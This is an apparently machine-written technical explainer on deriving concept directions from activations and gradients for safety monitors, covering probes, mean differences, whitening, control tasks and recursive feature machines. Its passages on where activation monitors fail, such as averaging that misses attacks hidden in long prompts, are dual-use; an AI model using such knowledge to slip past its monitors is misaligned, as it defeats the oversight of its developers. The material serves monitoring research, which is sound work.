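# Gradient-derived and activation-derived concept directions for AI safety monitoring

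## Activations, gradients and what a monitor needs from a direction

A concept direction is a vector that represents one concept, such as deception or harmfulness, in the internal state of a neural network. A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and many concepts correspond to a shift of those numbers in a roughly fixed direction. While the model processes a request, a safety monitor measures how far the internal state lies along the direction for, say, cyberattacks, and raises a flag when the measurement is high. The model already computes these numbers, so the check adds very little computation. Google runs detectors of this general kind on its Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how they were built.

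Researchers can find concept directions by statistically comparing internal states with and without the concept, or by taking derivatives, which measure how strongly some output responds to a small change in the internal state. The two methods can return quite different vectors for the same concept. A direction can also track a concept almost perfectly without affecting what the model does next.

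### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a stack of layers then updates that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of this process. Each layer takes its input from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

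An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, so a 1,000-token prompt produces 32,000 activations, each containing 4,096 numbers.

There is no particular reason for each concept to have its own coordinate among the 4,096. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers look for directions, which mix many coordinates. When they report that harmfulness "has a direction", they usually mean that activations from harmful text lie further along some vector than activations from harmless text. This is a simplification, because some concepts occupy several dimensions or a curve. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping & Monitoring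 Models through their Internal Representations* that a straight line may be enough to read such a concept even when it is not enough to change it.

### From a direction to an alarm

The monitor scores an activation by projection: it multiplies the activation and the direction coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. With the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (2, 1), the score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. For a prompt of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a direction $w$, the simplest monitor in the Gemini work averages the token scores,

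$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j ,$$

adds a constant, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and raises a flag if it exceeds a threshold.

Averaging is one way to combine the scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several others, including the maximum over tokens, the last token's score alone, and the highest average over any short window. The choice matters because averaging can dilute a single high score in a long prompt. Suppose one token scores 5 and all the others score 0. The average is 0.5 in a ten-token prompt but 0.005 in a thousand-token prompt, so a threshold of 0.3 catches only the short one.

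Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, but a deployed monitor also needs a threshold. Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. A linear monitor that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 13.69% of short attack prompts and wrongly flagged 1.05% of ordinary short ones. If one request in 10,000 were an attack (an invented rate), then in a million requests the monitor would catch about 86 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10,500 false alarms. For this reason, the Gemini team weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when it set thresholds.

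Those error rates hold only for data like the test data. They can be much higher under a distribution shift, when the data a monitor meets in use differs from the data developers fitted it on. On very long prompts, with an attack hidden in whole code repositories, the same linear monitor missed 99.13% of attacks. Much of this failure came from the averaging. A linear probe that used the maximum of a moving average over tokens missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, but false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%. So a monitor with a good direction can still fail because of how it combines scores or where its threshold is set.

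### Gradients and Jacobians

Imagine a model that screens résumés and has an activation of only two numbers, $g$ and $q$. Let $g$ be +1 if the applicant is a man and −1 if she is a woman, and let $q$ measure experience. Suppose the model's hiring score is

$$s = 3q + gq .$$

The gradient of $s$ is the list of its slopes, one for each number in the activation. The slope in $g$ is $q$, and the slope in $q$ is $3 + g$. For a man with $q = 2$ the gradient is (2, 4), so raising his experience by 0.01 raises his score by 0.04. The slope along any other direction is the projection of the gradient onto that direction.

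A gradient measures how the score responds to small changes around a single input. For an applicant with no experience, $q = 0$ and the slope in $g$ is zero, so a gradient taken on that résumé alone would suggest that gender has no effect on the score, even though it does for every other applicant.

A Jacobian does the same job for several outputs at once. Let the toy model also compute $p = 2g$, a score for opening its reply with "Mr" rather than "Ms". The Jacobian stacks the two gradients as rows, which for the man with $q = 2$ gives

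$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the Jacobian from one layer's activation to a later layer's activation has almost 17 million entries.

### Encoded and used

If the hiring score is instead $s = 3q$ and nothing else changes, the activations stay the same, and a detector can still recover every applicant's gender from $g$ without error. But the gradient of the hiring score is now (0, 3). The model still encodes gender, meaning that one can read it from the activations, and the hiring score does not use it, meaning that changing it inside the model would not change the score. The greeting still uses gender, so whether a model uses a concept depends on which output one considers.

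*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared thirteen models on résumés labelled male or female. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to men 1.92 percentage points more often than to women, Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, and Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no measurable gap. A model with no overall gap could still favour men on some résumés and women on others. The size of the gap can also depend on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found racial gaps under 2% in four open models when the prompts were simple. When they added a company's name, location and culture statement, the gap in one of the models, Mistral Small 24B, reached 11%. They then reset each activation's position along the race and gender directions to a neutral midpoint, and all the gaps fell below 2.5%. This is good evidence that the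 models had been using the information along those directions.

Models also commonly encode concepts they don't use. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied models that miscount the letters in a word. Classifiers trained on the activations recovered the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, whether the model's own answer was right or wrong. Fel and colleagues deliberately separated encoding from use in an image model. They trained it to tell waterbirds from landbirds using pictures in which the background always matched the bird, so the background worked as a shortcut. With ordinary training, accuracy was 51.6% on the combination of bird and background that the model classified worst. Penalising the model's gradient along the background direction raised this above 93%, and the original direction still detected the background with an AUROC near 1.

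This also applies to biological networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those regions predicted how people categorised it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states that being extractable is necessary but not sufficient for a property to be used. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties from a model and found no correlation between how well a classifier could read a property and how much the task depended on it.

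### Detecting, steering and ablating

Given an activation $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, one can do three things:

- detect the concept, by computing the score $h \cdot v$;
- steer the model, by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ for some strength $\alpha$;
- ablate the direction, by replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)v$, which sets the score to zero.

A vector that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer a model well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on 500 concepts in two of Google's open Gemma models. The difference between the average activation with a concept and the average without it detected concepts with a mean AUROC of 0.942. The weights of a linear classifier achieved 0.940, which is statistically indistinguishable. As steering vectors, the first scored more than twice as high as the second, but both scored low: 0.239 and 0.098 on a scale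 from 0 to 2.

Steering along a direction that detects a concept well can backfire. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The mean-difference direction separated real from invented places perfectly. They added this direction to the activations to increase refusals, but the model fabricated more answers. In the same model, a single direction both detected and controlled whether an answer was wrapped in code formatting, so one direction can sometimes do both.

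A vector that steers a model well can also be a poor detector. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a direction for a person's expertise and applied it to a hiring task. Steering Llama-3-8B against this direction cut the hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. But when the model judged résumés without steering, the candidates it rejected often scored higher on expertise than those it accepted.

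Detection, steering and ablation depend on different facts. Detection requires two groups of activations to differ along $v$, for whatever reason. Steering requires the later layers to respond to a push along $v$, often a push larger than any ordinary text produces. Ablation requires the model to depend on the removed component. It can miss a component the model was using if a second copy of the information exists elsewhere. It can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept if the removal damages the model generally. Karvonen and Marks found that setting the demographic directions to zero severely impaired the Gemma-3 models, so they used a midpoint instead.

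### Three sources of a direction

The statistical route works on activations alone. It includes the mean difference and the linear probe, a linear classifier whose weight vector serves as the direction. (These two can disagree on the same data, because a filter that best separates two groups need not match the pattern by which they differ.)

The word "gradient" covers two different kinds of derivative. A detector gradient is the derivative of a detector trained on activations. Recursive feature machines use this kind, extracting directions from a predictor's sensitivity to its inputs. A model gradient is the derivative of the model's own output, or of a loss on that output. The Jacobian lens uses model gradients, averaging Jacobians over many prompts to map an activation to words the model is disposed to say.

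The toy screener shows what each kind of direction is sensitive to. The example uses a trained gender detector that outputs $g$, the two versions of the hiring score, and a sample in which men and women have the same average experience.

| Source of the direction | If $s = 3q$ | If $s = 3q + gq$ (man, $q = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, men minus women | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient of the gender detector | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
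| Gradient of the hiring score | (0, 3) | (2, 4) |

Only the bottom row changes when the model starts to use gender. A detector gradient describes the detector, so it would stay the same even if one rebuilt everything above the layer the detector reads. The model gradient is also limited, because it has no labels. The vector (2, 4) shows what the hiring score responds to, but not which part is gender and which is experience.

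### When the direction reads something else

Now suppose that every man in the sample happens to have $q = 3$ and every woman $q = 1$. The mean difference becomes (2, 2), which separates the sample perfectly, with a score of 8 for each man and 0 for each woman. But when the monitor is used on new people, a woman with $q = 5$ scores 8 and a man with $q = 1$ scores 4. Experience was a confound, a property that was correlated with the concept in the training data but is distinct from it. Held-out data from the same sample could not have exposed this, because it would contain the same correlation.

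Early attempts to find a direction for truth seem to have had a similar problem. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses classifiers that separated true statements from false ones in training but did poorly on negated versions of similar statements. They had apparently learned some property that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones.

Directions that the model itself uses may be more reliable when inputs change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) give this idea some support in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a model's answer was correct after a change in the inputs, such as a lira sign replacing a dollar sign in a question about prices. Their best method checked whether the model was still computing the intermediate quantities it needed for the task, and it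 improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. But this is a favourable case, because correctness depends on the model's own mechanism almost by definition. A monitor for harmful requests has to detect a property of the text, so a direction that encodes the concept may be enough even if the model doesn't use it, provided the direction tracks harmfulness and not, say, the vocabulary of computer security. Monitoring for deception is harder, because a model can represent the idea of lying when it is summarising a novel about a con man, and a direction that merely registers the idea would flag the summary.

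## Directions estimated from activation statistics

To get a direction from activations, researchers collect prompts with and without the concept, choose a token position and a layer, record the model's activations there, and reduce the two groups to one vector. The choice of prompts, token position and layer can affect the result more than the method used to reduce the activations to a vector.

### Recording the activations

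Researchers often produce the two groups by adding an instruction to some of the prompts. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) asked a Llama model for its thoughts on each of 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness". To find a direction for the fear of marriage, they told the model in half of the prompts to speak as someone with that fear.

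*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) estimates directions from matched pairs, each containing a correct solution to a programming task and a failed attempt at the same task. Such pairs also differ in length, variable names and structure, so the team made cleaner pairs by putting a single small bug into a correct program. On BigCodeBench, directions from the cleaner pairs distinguished correct from buggy programs in new pairs of the same kind with high accuracy, but they were no better than directions from the original pairs at picking the correct program out of the benchmark's own candidates.

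The labels can be based on the correct answers or on the model's answers. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) grouped arguments by whether the model had classified them as valid, because it studied the model's own judgments. Using the model's answers would usually be the wrong choice for a monitor, since the direction would reproduce the model's mistakes.

Researchers must also choose which token's activation to record. In most language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. Many researchers therefore record that one, and others average over all the tokens of the response. The choice can make a large difference. In the Llama experiments, every prompt ended with the same four formatting tokens. Using directions from one of these tokens, Davarmanesh and colleagues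 could steer the model towards 74.5% of the fears they tried, compared with between 9.3% and 12.1% for the other three. For moods, a different token worked best, with a success rate of 99.0%. The team did better overall by choosing, at each layer, the token that attended most to the added instruction. This raised average success to 78.2%, from 61.3% for the best fixed token. These figures are for steering, and detection may be less sensitive to the token.

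Researchers usually fit a direction at every layer and keep the one that works best on a validation set, because there is no formula for the best layer. After choosing a layer this way, Ribeiro and colleagues measured accuracy on a third set of tasks, since the chosen layer's validation score is partly due to luck.

### Four estimators

Let $\mu_+$ be the average activation with the concept and $\mu_-$ the average without it. The mean-difference direction is

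$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_- .$$

It has no settings to tune, and it ignores how widely the activations scatter around each average.

A logistic probe takes that scatter into account. With labels $y_i$ of 1 or 0, it consists of the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \Big[ y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x_i + b)}} .$$

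Here $p_i$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that example $i$ has the concept. Examples that the probe classifies wrongly or with low confidence influence $w$ the most. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that $w$ can separate the groups better than the mean difference when the averages are a poor guide to where the groups divide. The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights and also affects the direction of $w$, which shrinks and turns towards the mean difference as $\lambda$ becomes very large. Two logistic probes trained on the same data with different values of $\lambda$ can therefore point in different directions.

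Fisher's discriminant has a closed formula,

$$w = S^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $S$ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how the coordinates vary together among examples with the same label. Of all directions, this one has the largest squared gap between the two average scores relative to the variance of the scores within each group. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other classifier can beat it.

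The fourth estimator requires pairs. For each pair, one takes the difference $d_i = x_i^+ - x_i^-$, subtracts the average difference $\bar d$, and finds the first principal component, the direction along which the results vary most:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_i \big(v^\top (d_i - \bar d)\big)^2 .$$

This doesn't determine which end of the direction means "present", so researchers use labelled examples to set the sign. Subtracting $\bar d$ can also remove the direction they are looking for. If every difference runs from "without" to "with", $\bar d$ is the mean difference between the two, and subtracting it removes that direction. Randomly swapping the order within pairs avoids this by making $\bar d$ close to zero.

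A principal component also misses the concept if something else, such as program length, varies more across the pairs. The mean difference still captures the concept, but it includes everything else that differs on average between the groups. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two methods on code correctness, and the mean difference was generally better on both benchmarks, BigCodeBench and HumanEval. The choice of method accounted for 14% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench and 3% on HumanEval. The position where they read the activations accounted for more, 20% and 6% respectively. Averaging over the response worked better on BigCodeBench, while using the last token worked better on HumanEval. With the best combination of method and position on BigCodeBench, using the directions to choose among four candidate programs gave the correct one 71.2% to 77.4% of the time across the four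 models.

Mean differences also tend to be more repeatable than probe weights. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split its topics into halves, estimated a direction from each half, and measured how well the two agreed, with 1 as perfect agreement. For English text at the last token in the model E2B, mean differences scored 0.858 and logistic weights 0.516. In Hausa they scored 0.708 and 0.298, and in Yoruba neither method gave a repeatable direction. The study used one fixed penalty and did not choose layers to suit the probe, so a better-tuned probe might close some of the gap. Two probes can also point in quite different directions and still classify almost equally well.

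### Filters and patterns

A probe estimates the weights that best recover a concept from activations, while a mean difference estimates how activations move when the concept changes. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain this distinction in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one electrode records a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second recording from the first, so the probe's weights are (1, −1). But a change in the signal affects only the first recording, so the mean difference points along (1, 0).

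Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) a filter, the direction that best recovers the signal, and (1, 0) a pattern, the direction in which the data move when the signal changes. A filter can put a large weight on a channel that contains no signal, because that channel helps to cancel noise. In another of their examples, the channel without signal gets twice the weight of the channel with it. A surgeon who used the weights to locate the source of the signal could therefore operate in the wrong place.

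The weights of a logistic probe or a Fisher discriminant form a filter, and a mean difference is a pattern. For a single concept, with $\Sigma$ the covariance of all the activations, one can convert between the filter $w$ and the pattern $a$:

$$a \propto \Sigma w, \qquad w \propto \Sigma^{-1} a .$$

The two point the same way if the activations vary equally in all directions.

Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a distractor made up 60% of the data and the signal only 10%. The classifiers' weights correlated with the true pattern at between 0.44 and 0.76. After conversion, they correlated at 0.96 to 0.99. The covariance of each channel with the label, which is proportional to the mean difference, matched the true pattern equally well. The raw weights also varied much more between datasets, because they depend on the noise, which differed in each dataset.

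This probably partly explains why mean differences made better steering vectors than probe weights in *AxBench*. Adding a pattern moves the activation roughly as the concept would, whereas adding a filter also moves it along coordinates that are in the filter only to cancel noise.

The distinction matters for ablation too. Fel and colleagues show that projecting out a single direction makes the concept unreadable to every linear probe only if that direction is the pattern. Let $c$ be the list of covariances between each coordinate and the concept, which is proportional to the pattern. Projecting out a unit vector $u$ changes $c$ to

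$$c - (u^\top c)\,u ,$$

and this is zero only if $u$ points along $c$. If one projects out a filter instead, one probe stops working, but a new probe trained on what remains can still find the concept.

All of this assumes that the data contain no confound.

### From the filter to the pattern in small steps

Fisher's discriminant and the mean difference are two points on a continuous scale. Fel and colleagues show this with continuum regression, a statistical method from 1990. For a direction $v$ of length 1, let $R^2(v)$ be the squared correlation between the score $v^\top x$ and the label, and let $V(v)$ be the variance of the score. One then picks the direction that maximises

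$$J_\gamma(v) = R^2(v)\, V(v)^\gamma .$$

With $\gamma = 0$ only correlation counts, and the answer is Fisher's discriminant. With $\gamma = 1$ and two groups of equal size, the product works out to

$$R^2(v)\,V(v) = \tfrac14 \big(v^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\big)^2 ,$$

which is largest when $v$ points along the mean difference. As $\gamma$ grows further, variance dominates and $v$ turns towards the first principal component of the activations, which doesn't depend on the labels at all.

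Fel and colleagues tested directions from across this scale on the waterbird images, where the background perfectly predicted the type of bird in training. They kept the image model frozen, trained classifiers on top of it, and penalised each classifier's reliance on the background along the chosen direction. They then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. With Fisher's discriminant, it was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. A logistic probe's direction gave about 80%, and the mean difference about 90%. Accuracy stayed roughly level for $\gamma$ between 1 and 2 and fell beyond that range. Near $\gamma = 1.5$, the nonlinear classifier gained about 1.5 points, while the linear one did not improve.

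The direction that best predicted the background from the activations was the worst one for stopping a classifier from using the background. Fel and colleagues attribute this to Fisher's discriminant favouring directions in which activations vary little within each group. If training penalises only those directions, the classifier can still use background information from directions with more variance. The experiment covers one dataset and one image model and doesn't measure detection, so it isn't a reason to avoid probes in a monitor.

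### Whitening

Whitening rescales activations so that they have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations between coordinates:

$$\tilde x = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the activations. In these new coordinates the mean difference is $\Sigma^{-1/2}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, and an activation's score along it is

$$(\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu).$$

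This equals Fisher's discriminant score, up to scale and a constant. Using $\Sigma$ in place of $S$ changes the length of the vector but not its direction. Whitening followed by a mean difference therefore computes a filter.

Whitening helps detection when the activations vary a lot along a direction that overlaps with the mean difference but is unrelated to the concept. Without whitening, that variation would dominate the score.

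Whitening also helps when researchers compare two directions. If activations vary mostly along a few shared directions, vectors for unrelated concepts can look similar simply because both contain a lot of those directions. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) corrects for this with a whitened cosine,

$$\cos_w(r, s) = \frac{r^\top \Sigma^{-1} s}{\sqrt{(r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r)(s^\top \Sigma^{-1} s)}} .$$

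*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies a similar correction to the vectors that convert the residual stream into word scores.

The main danger is a bad estimate of $\Sigma$. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 4,096 or fewer examples has no inverse. Even with more examples, the smallest estimated variances are mostly sampling error, and inverting the matrix turns them into the largest weights.

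The usual remedy is to add a small constant $\kappa$ to every entry on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ before inverting it. The safety-direction study estimated $\Sigma$ from 600 prompts and added 0.001. In a model with more than 600 dimensions, some directions show no variation across those prompts, and the inverse multiplies anything along them by 1,000, so the choice of $\kappa$ can strongly affect the result. A very large $\kappa$ undoes the whitening and returns the plain mean difference, so tuning $\kappa$ is another way to move between the filter and the pattern.

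Whitening can also hurt when the noise changes after training, because a filter cancels the noise in its own training data. As a partial fix, Haufe and colleagues suggest keeping the pattern $a$, re-estimating $\Sigma$ from new data, and computing a new filter $\Sigma^{-1}a$. The new data need no labels, so a monitor's developers could in principle use ordinary traffic. This works only if the concept still moves the activations in the same direction.

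### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A linear probe with 4,096 weights can perfectly separate almost any set of up to 4,097 examples, however they are labelled. Testing on new examples usually exposes this memorisation, but not if the new examples share words or topics with the old ones. A probe that sorts words into parts of speech, for example, could learn each word's usual tag. It would then score well on new sentences even if the model did not represent grammar.

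Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. The model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. They trained the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, and called the difference in accuracy the probe's selectivity.

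They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real tags. Results on the random tags show that the large nonlinear probe could have got most of its accuracy from memorising words. Shrinking that probe helped a lot, but dropout, a popular way to prevent overfitting, did not. A linear probe also reached 96.3% accuracy on a version of the network whose upper layers were untrained, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

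Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which gives the probe a shortcut.

Control tasks remain a standard recommendation, including in the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Developers of a deception probe could adapt them by giving each scenario in their data a random label, training the probe on some prompts from every scenario, and testing it on the rest. A high score would show that the probe can predict labels just by recognising scenarios.

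*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the method because the random task doesn't resemble language. A real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity seemed misleading. Its new probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The likely problem is that accuracy on random tags depends not only on the probe but also on how easily words can be identified from the activations, which is a property of the model. In practice, the choice of control may matter less than having one. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared selectivity with a rival criterion on English,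 French and Spanish, and the two largely agreed about which probes were better.

A control task cannot detect a confound. In the toy résumé example, a probe could have high selectivity and still detect experience instead of gender, because the activations encode both. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) address this by predicting the activations from a list of known properties, removing one property at a time, and measuring how much worse the prediction gets. If grammatical category were only a by-product of word identity, removing it would not worsen the prediction as long as word identity stayed in the list. In the text and speech models they tested, grammatical category and word identity each contributed separately to the prediction. The method can separate only the properties that researchers think to include.

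## Directions from the gradients of a trained detector

A linear probe's weight vector can serve directly as a concept direction. A nonlinear detector has no such vector, because the same small change to an activation can raise its score for one prompt and lower it for another. The recursive feature machine (RFM) extracts directions from a nonlinear detector by combining the detector's gradients over the training data. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Pandit and Belkin introduced it in *Science* in 2024 as a general learning algorithm. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language model activations. *Science* published a later version of that work in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*.

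### The algorithm

The method starts with $n$ prompts, each with a label $y_i$ of 1 or 0, and their last-token activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at one layer. For example, MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes a search for the concept "conspiracy theorist" that used 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones.

RFM first fits a detector by kernel ridge regression, which scores a new activation by its similarity to the training examples. The similarity of two activations $x$ and $z$ is

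$$K_M(x,z) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)}\Big).$$

The bandwidth $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix $M$ sets how much each direction contributes to the distance. At the start $M$ is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally. The detector is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i K_M(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y ,$$

where $K$ holds the similarities between all pairs of training examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty that limits overfitting.

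The algorithm then takes the gradient of $f$ at every training example and averages the outer products of these gradients. This gives the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

$$M_{\text{new}} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top .$$

For a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$v^\top M_{\text{new}}\, v = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big(v^\top \nabla f(x_i)\big)^2 ,$$

which is the average squared slope of the detector's score along $v$. The value is large if small steps along $v$ change the score a lot, and zero if they never change it.

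Next, the algorithm puts the new matrix into the kernel and refits the detector. Differences along directions that barely affect the score now add little to the distance. For instance, if prompt length doesn't affect the score, a long prompt and a short one can count as close neighbours. Beaglehole and colleagues usually ran eight rounds of this at each layer. They then took the top eigenvectors of the final matrix as concept directions. The top eigenvector is the direction with the largest average squared slope, and each later one has the largest among directions perpendicular to those before it.

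Squaring the slopes matters when a concept has two opposite forms. Suppose one coordinate encodes temperature, with hot at +2, mild at 0 and cold at −2, and a monitor should flag extreme temperatures. If hot and cold prompts are equally common, the extreme and mild prompts have the same mean, so the difference in means is zero. A detector that squares the coordinate would work, and its slopes are 4 for hot, 0 for mild and −4 for cold. The slopes average to zero but their squares do not, so the AGOP still identifies the temperature direction. The monitor would also need a second nonlinear detector that takes the coordinate as input, because no single threshold flags both +2 and −2 but not 0.

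Squaring also loses the sign. The gradients $g$ and $-g$ have the same outer product, so the AGOP cannot show which end of an eigenvector means that the concept is present. Beaglehole and colleagues restore the sign by projecting the training activations onto the eigenvector and flipping it if the projections correlate negatively with the labels:

$$v \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}\big(\operatorname{corr}(v^\top x_i,\, y_i)\big)\, v .$$

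In the temperature example, this correlation is zero, so the rule is inconclusive. It should work well for concepts with a clear "more" and "less".

The procedure takes little compute because computing the gradients requires no backward pass through the language model. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding a concept and steering towards it takes less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor and uses fewer than 500 training examples.

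### The linear case

Suppose the detector is linear, with $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. Its gradient is $w$ at every activation, so

$$M = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n w w^\top = w w^\top .$$

This matrix maps $w$ to $\lVert w \rVert^2 w$ and any vector perpendicular to $w$ to zero. Its top eigenvector is therefore $w$ scaled to length 1, so the method returns the probe's own weight vector. The same is true of a logistic probe, because the sigmoid changes the length of the gradient but not the line along which it points. Like any probe weights, this vector is a filter, so it can give weight to coordinates that only help cancel noise.

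Repeating the procedure adds little in this case. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, analysed a linear version that rescales the activations between fits, using a root of the AGOP. They showed that each round amounts to least squares with an adjusted penalty. For a single label, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, w^\top P w, \qquad P = (w_{\text{old}} w_{\text{old}}^\top + \epsilon I)^{-1/2},$$

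where $w_{\text{old}}$ is the previous round's weight vector and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The penalty is lower along the old weight vector than across it. As the rounds continue, the weights converge, and with one label the equation for the endpoint is that of an ordinary ridge probe with a penalty of $\lambda / \sqrt{\lVert w \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$. So the repetition only selects a different penalty strength, which a researcher could have found by tuning. With several labels it does more, because it favours solutions in which the labels share a few directions.

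For a single yes-or-no concept, then, the detector must be nonlinear for RFM to find anything that a well-tuned ridge probe could not. Cheng and colleagues also bounded the error from limited data. Under their assumptions, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ examples with $d$ coordinates. This is not very reassuring for concept detectors, which are often trained on a few hundred examples with several thousand coordinates.

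### The detector's gradients and the model's weights

The algorithm computes the AGOP from stored activations and labels, without differentiating the language model or running it again. The top eigenvector shows what the detector is sensitive to, which is only indirect evidence about what the language model uses. In the toy résumé screener, if experience were a confound in the detector's training data, the top eigenvector would point partly along experience, whether or not the hiring score depended on gender.

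This is easy to miss, because AGOP also has a place in the theory of how neural networks learn. Consider a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $g$ stand for everything the network computes afterwards, so that $f(x) = g(Wx)$. By the chain rule the gradient of $f$ is $W^\top \nabla g$, and the AGOP is

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\nabla f(x_i)^\top = W^\top C\, W ,$$

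where $C$ averages the outer products of $\nabla g$. In their 2024 work, Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed a closer connection: in a trained network, $W^\top W$ is approximately proportional to a power of the AGOP. Since $v^\top W^\top W v$ is the squared length of $Wv$, this would mean that training makes each layer amplify the input directions to which the network's output is most sensitive. They designed RFM to give the same ability to kernel methods, which have no layers of weights to train.

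In that theory, $f$ is the network's own output, but in a concept monitor it is a separate detector trained on the network's activations, so the connection with the network's weights does not carry over. The same formula would describe the network only if it used the network's own gradients.

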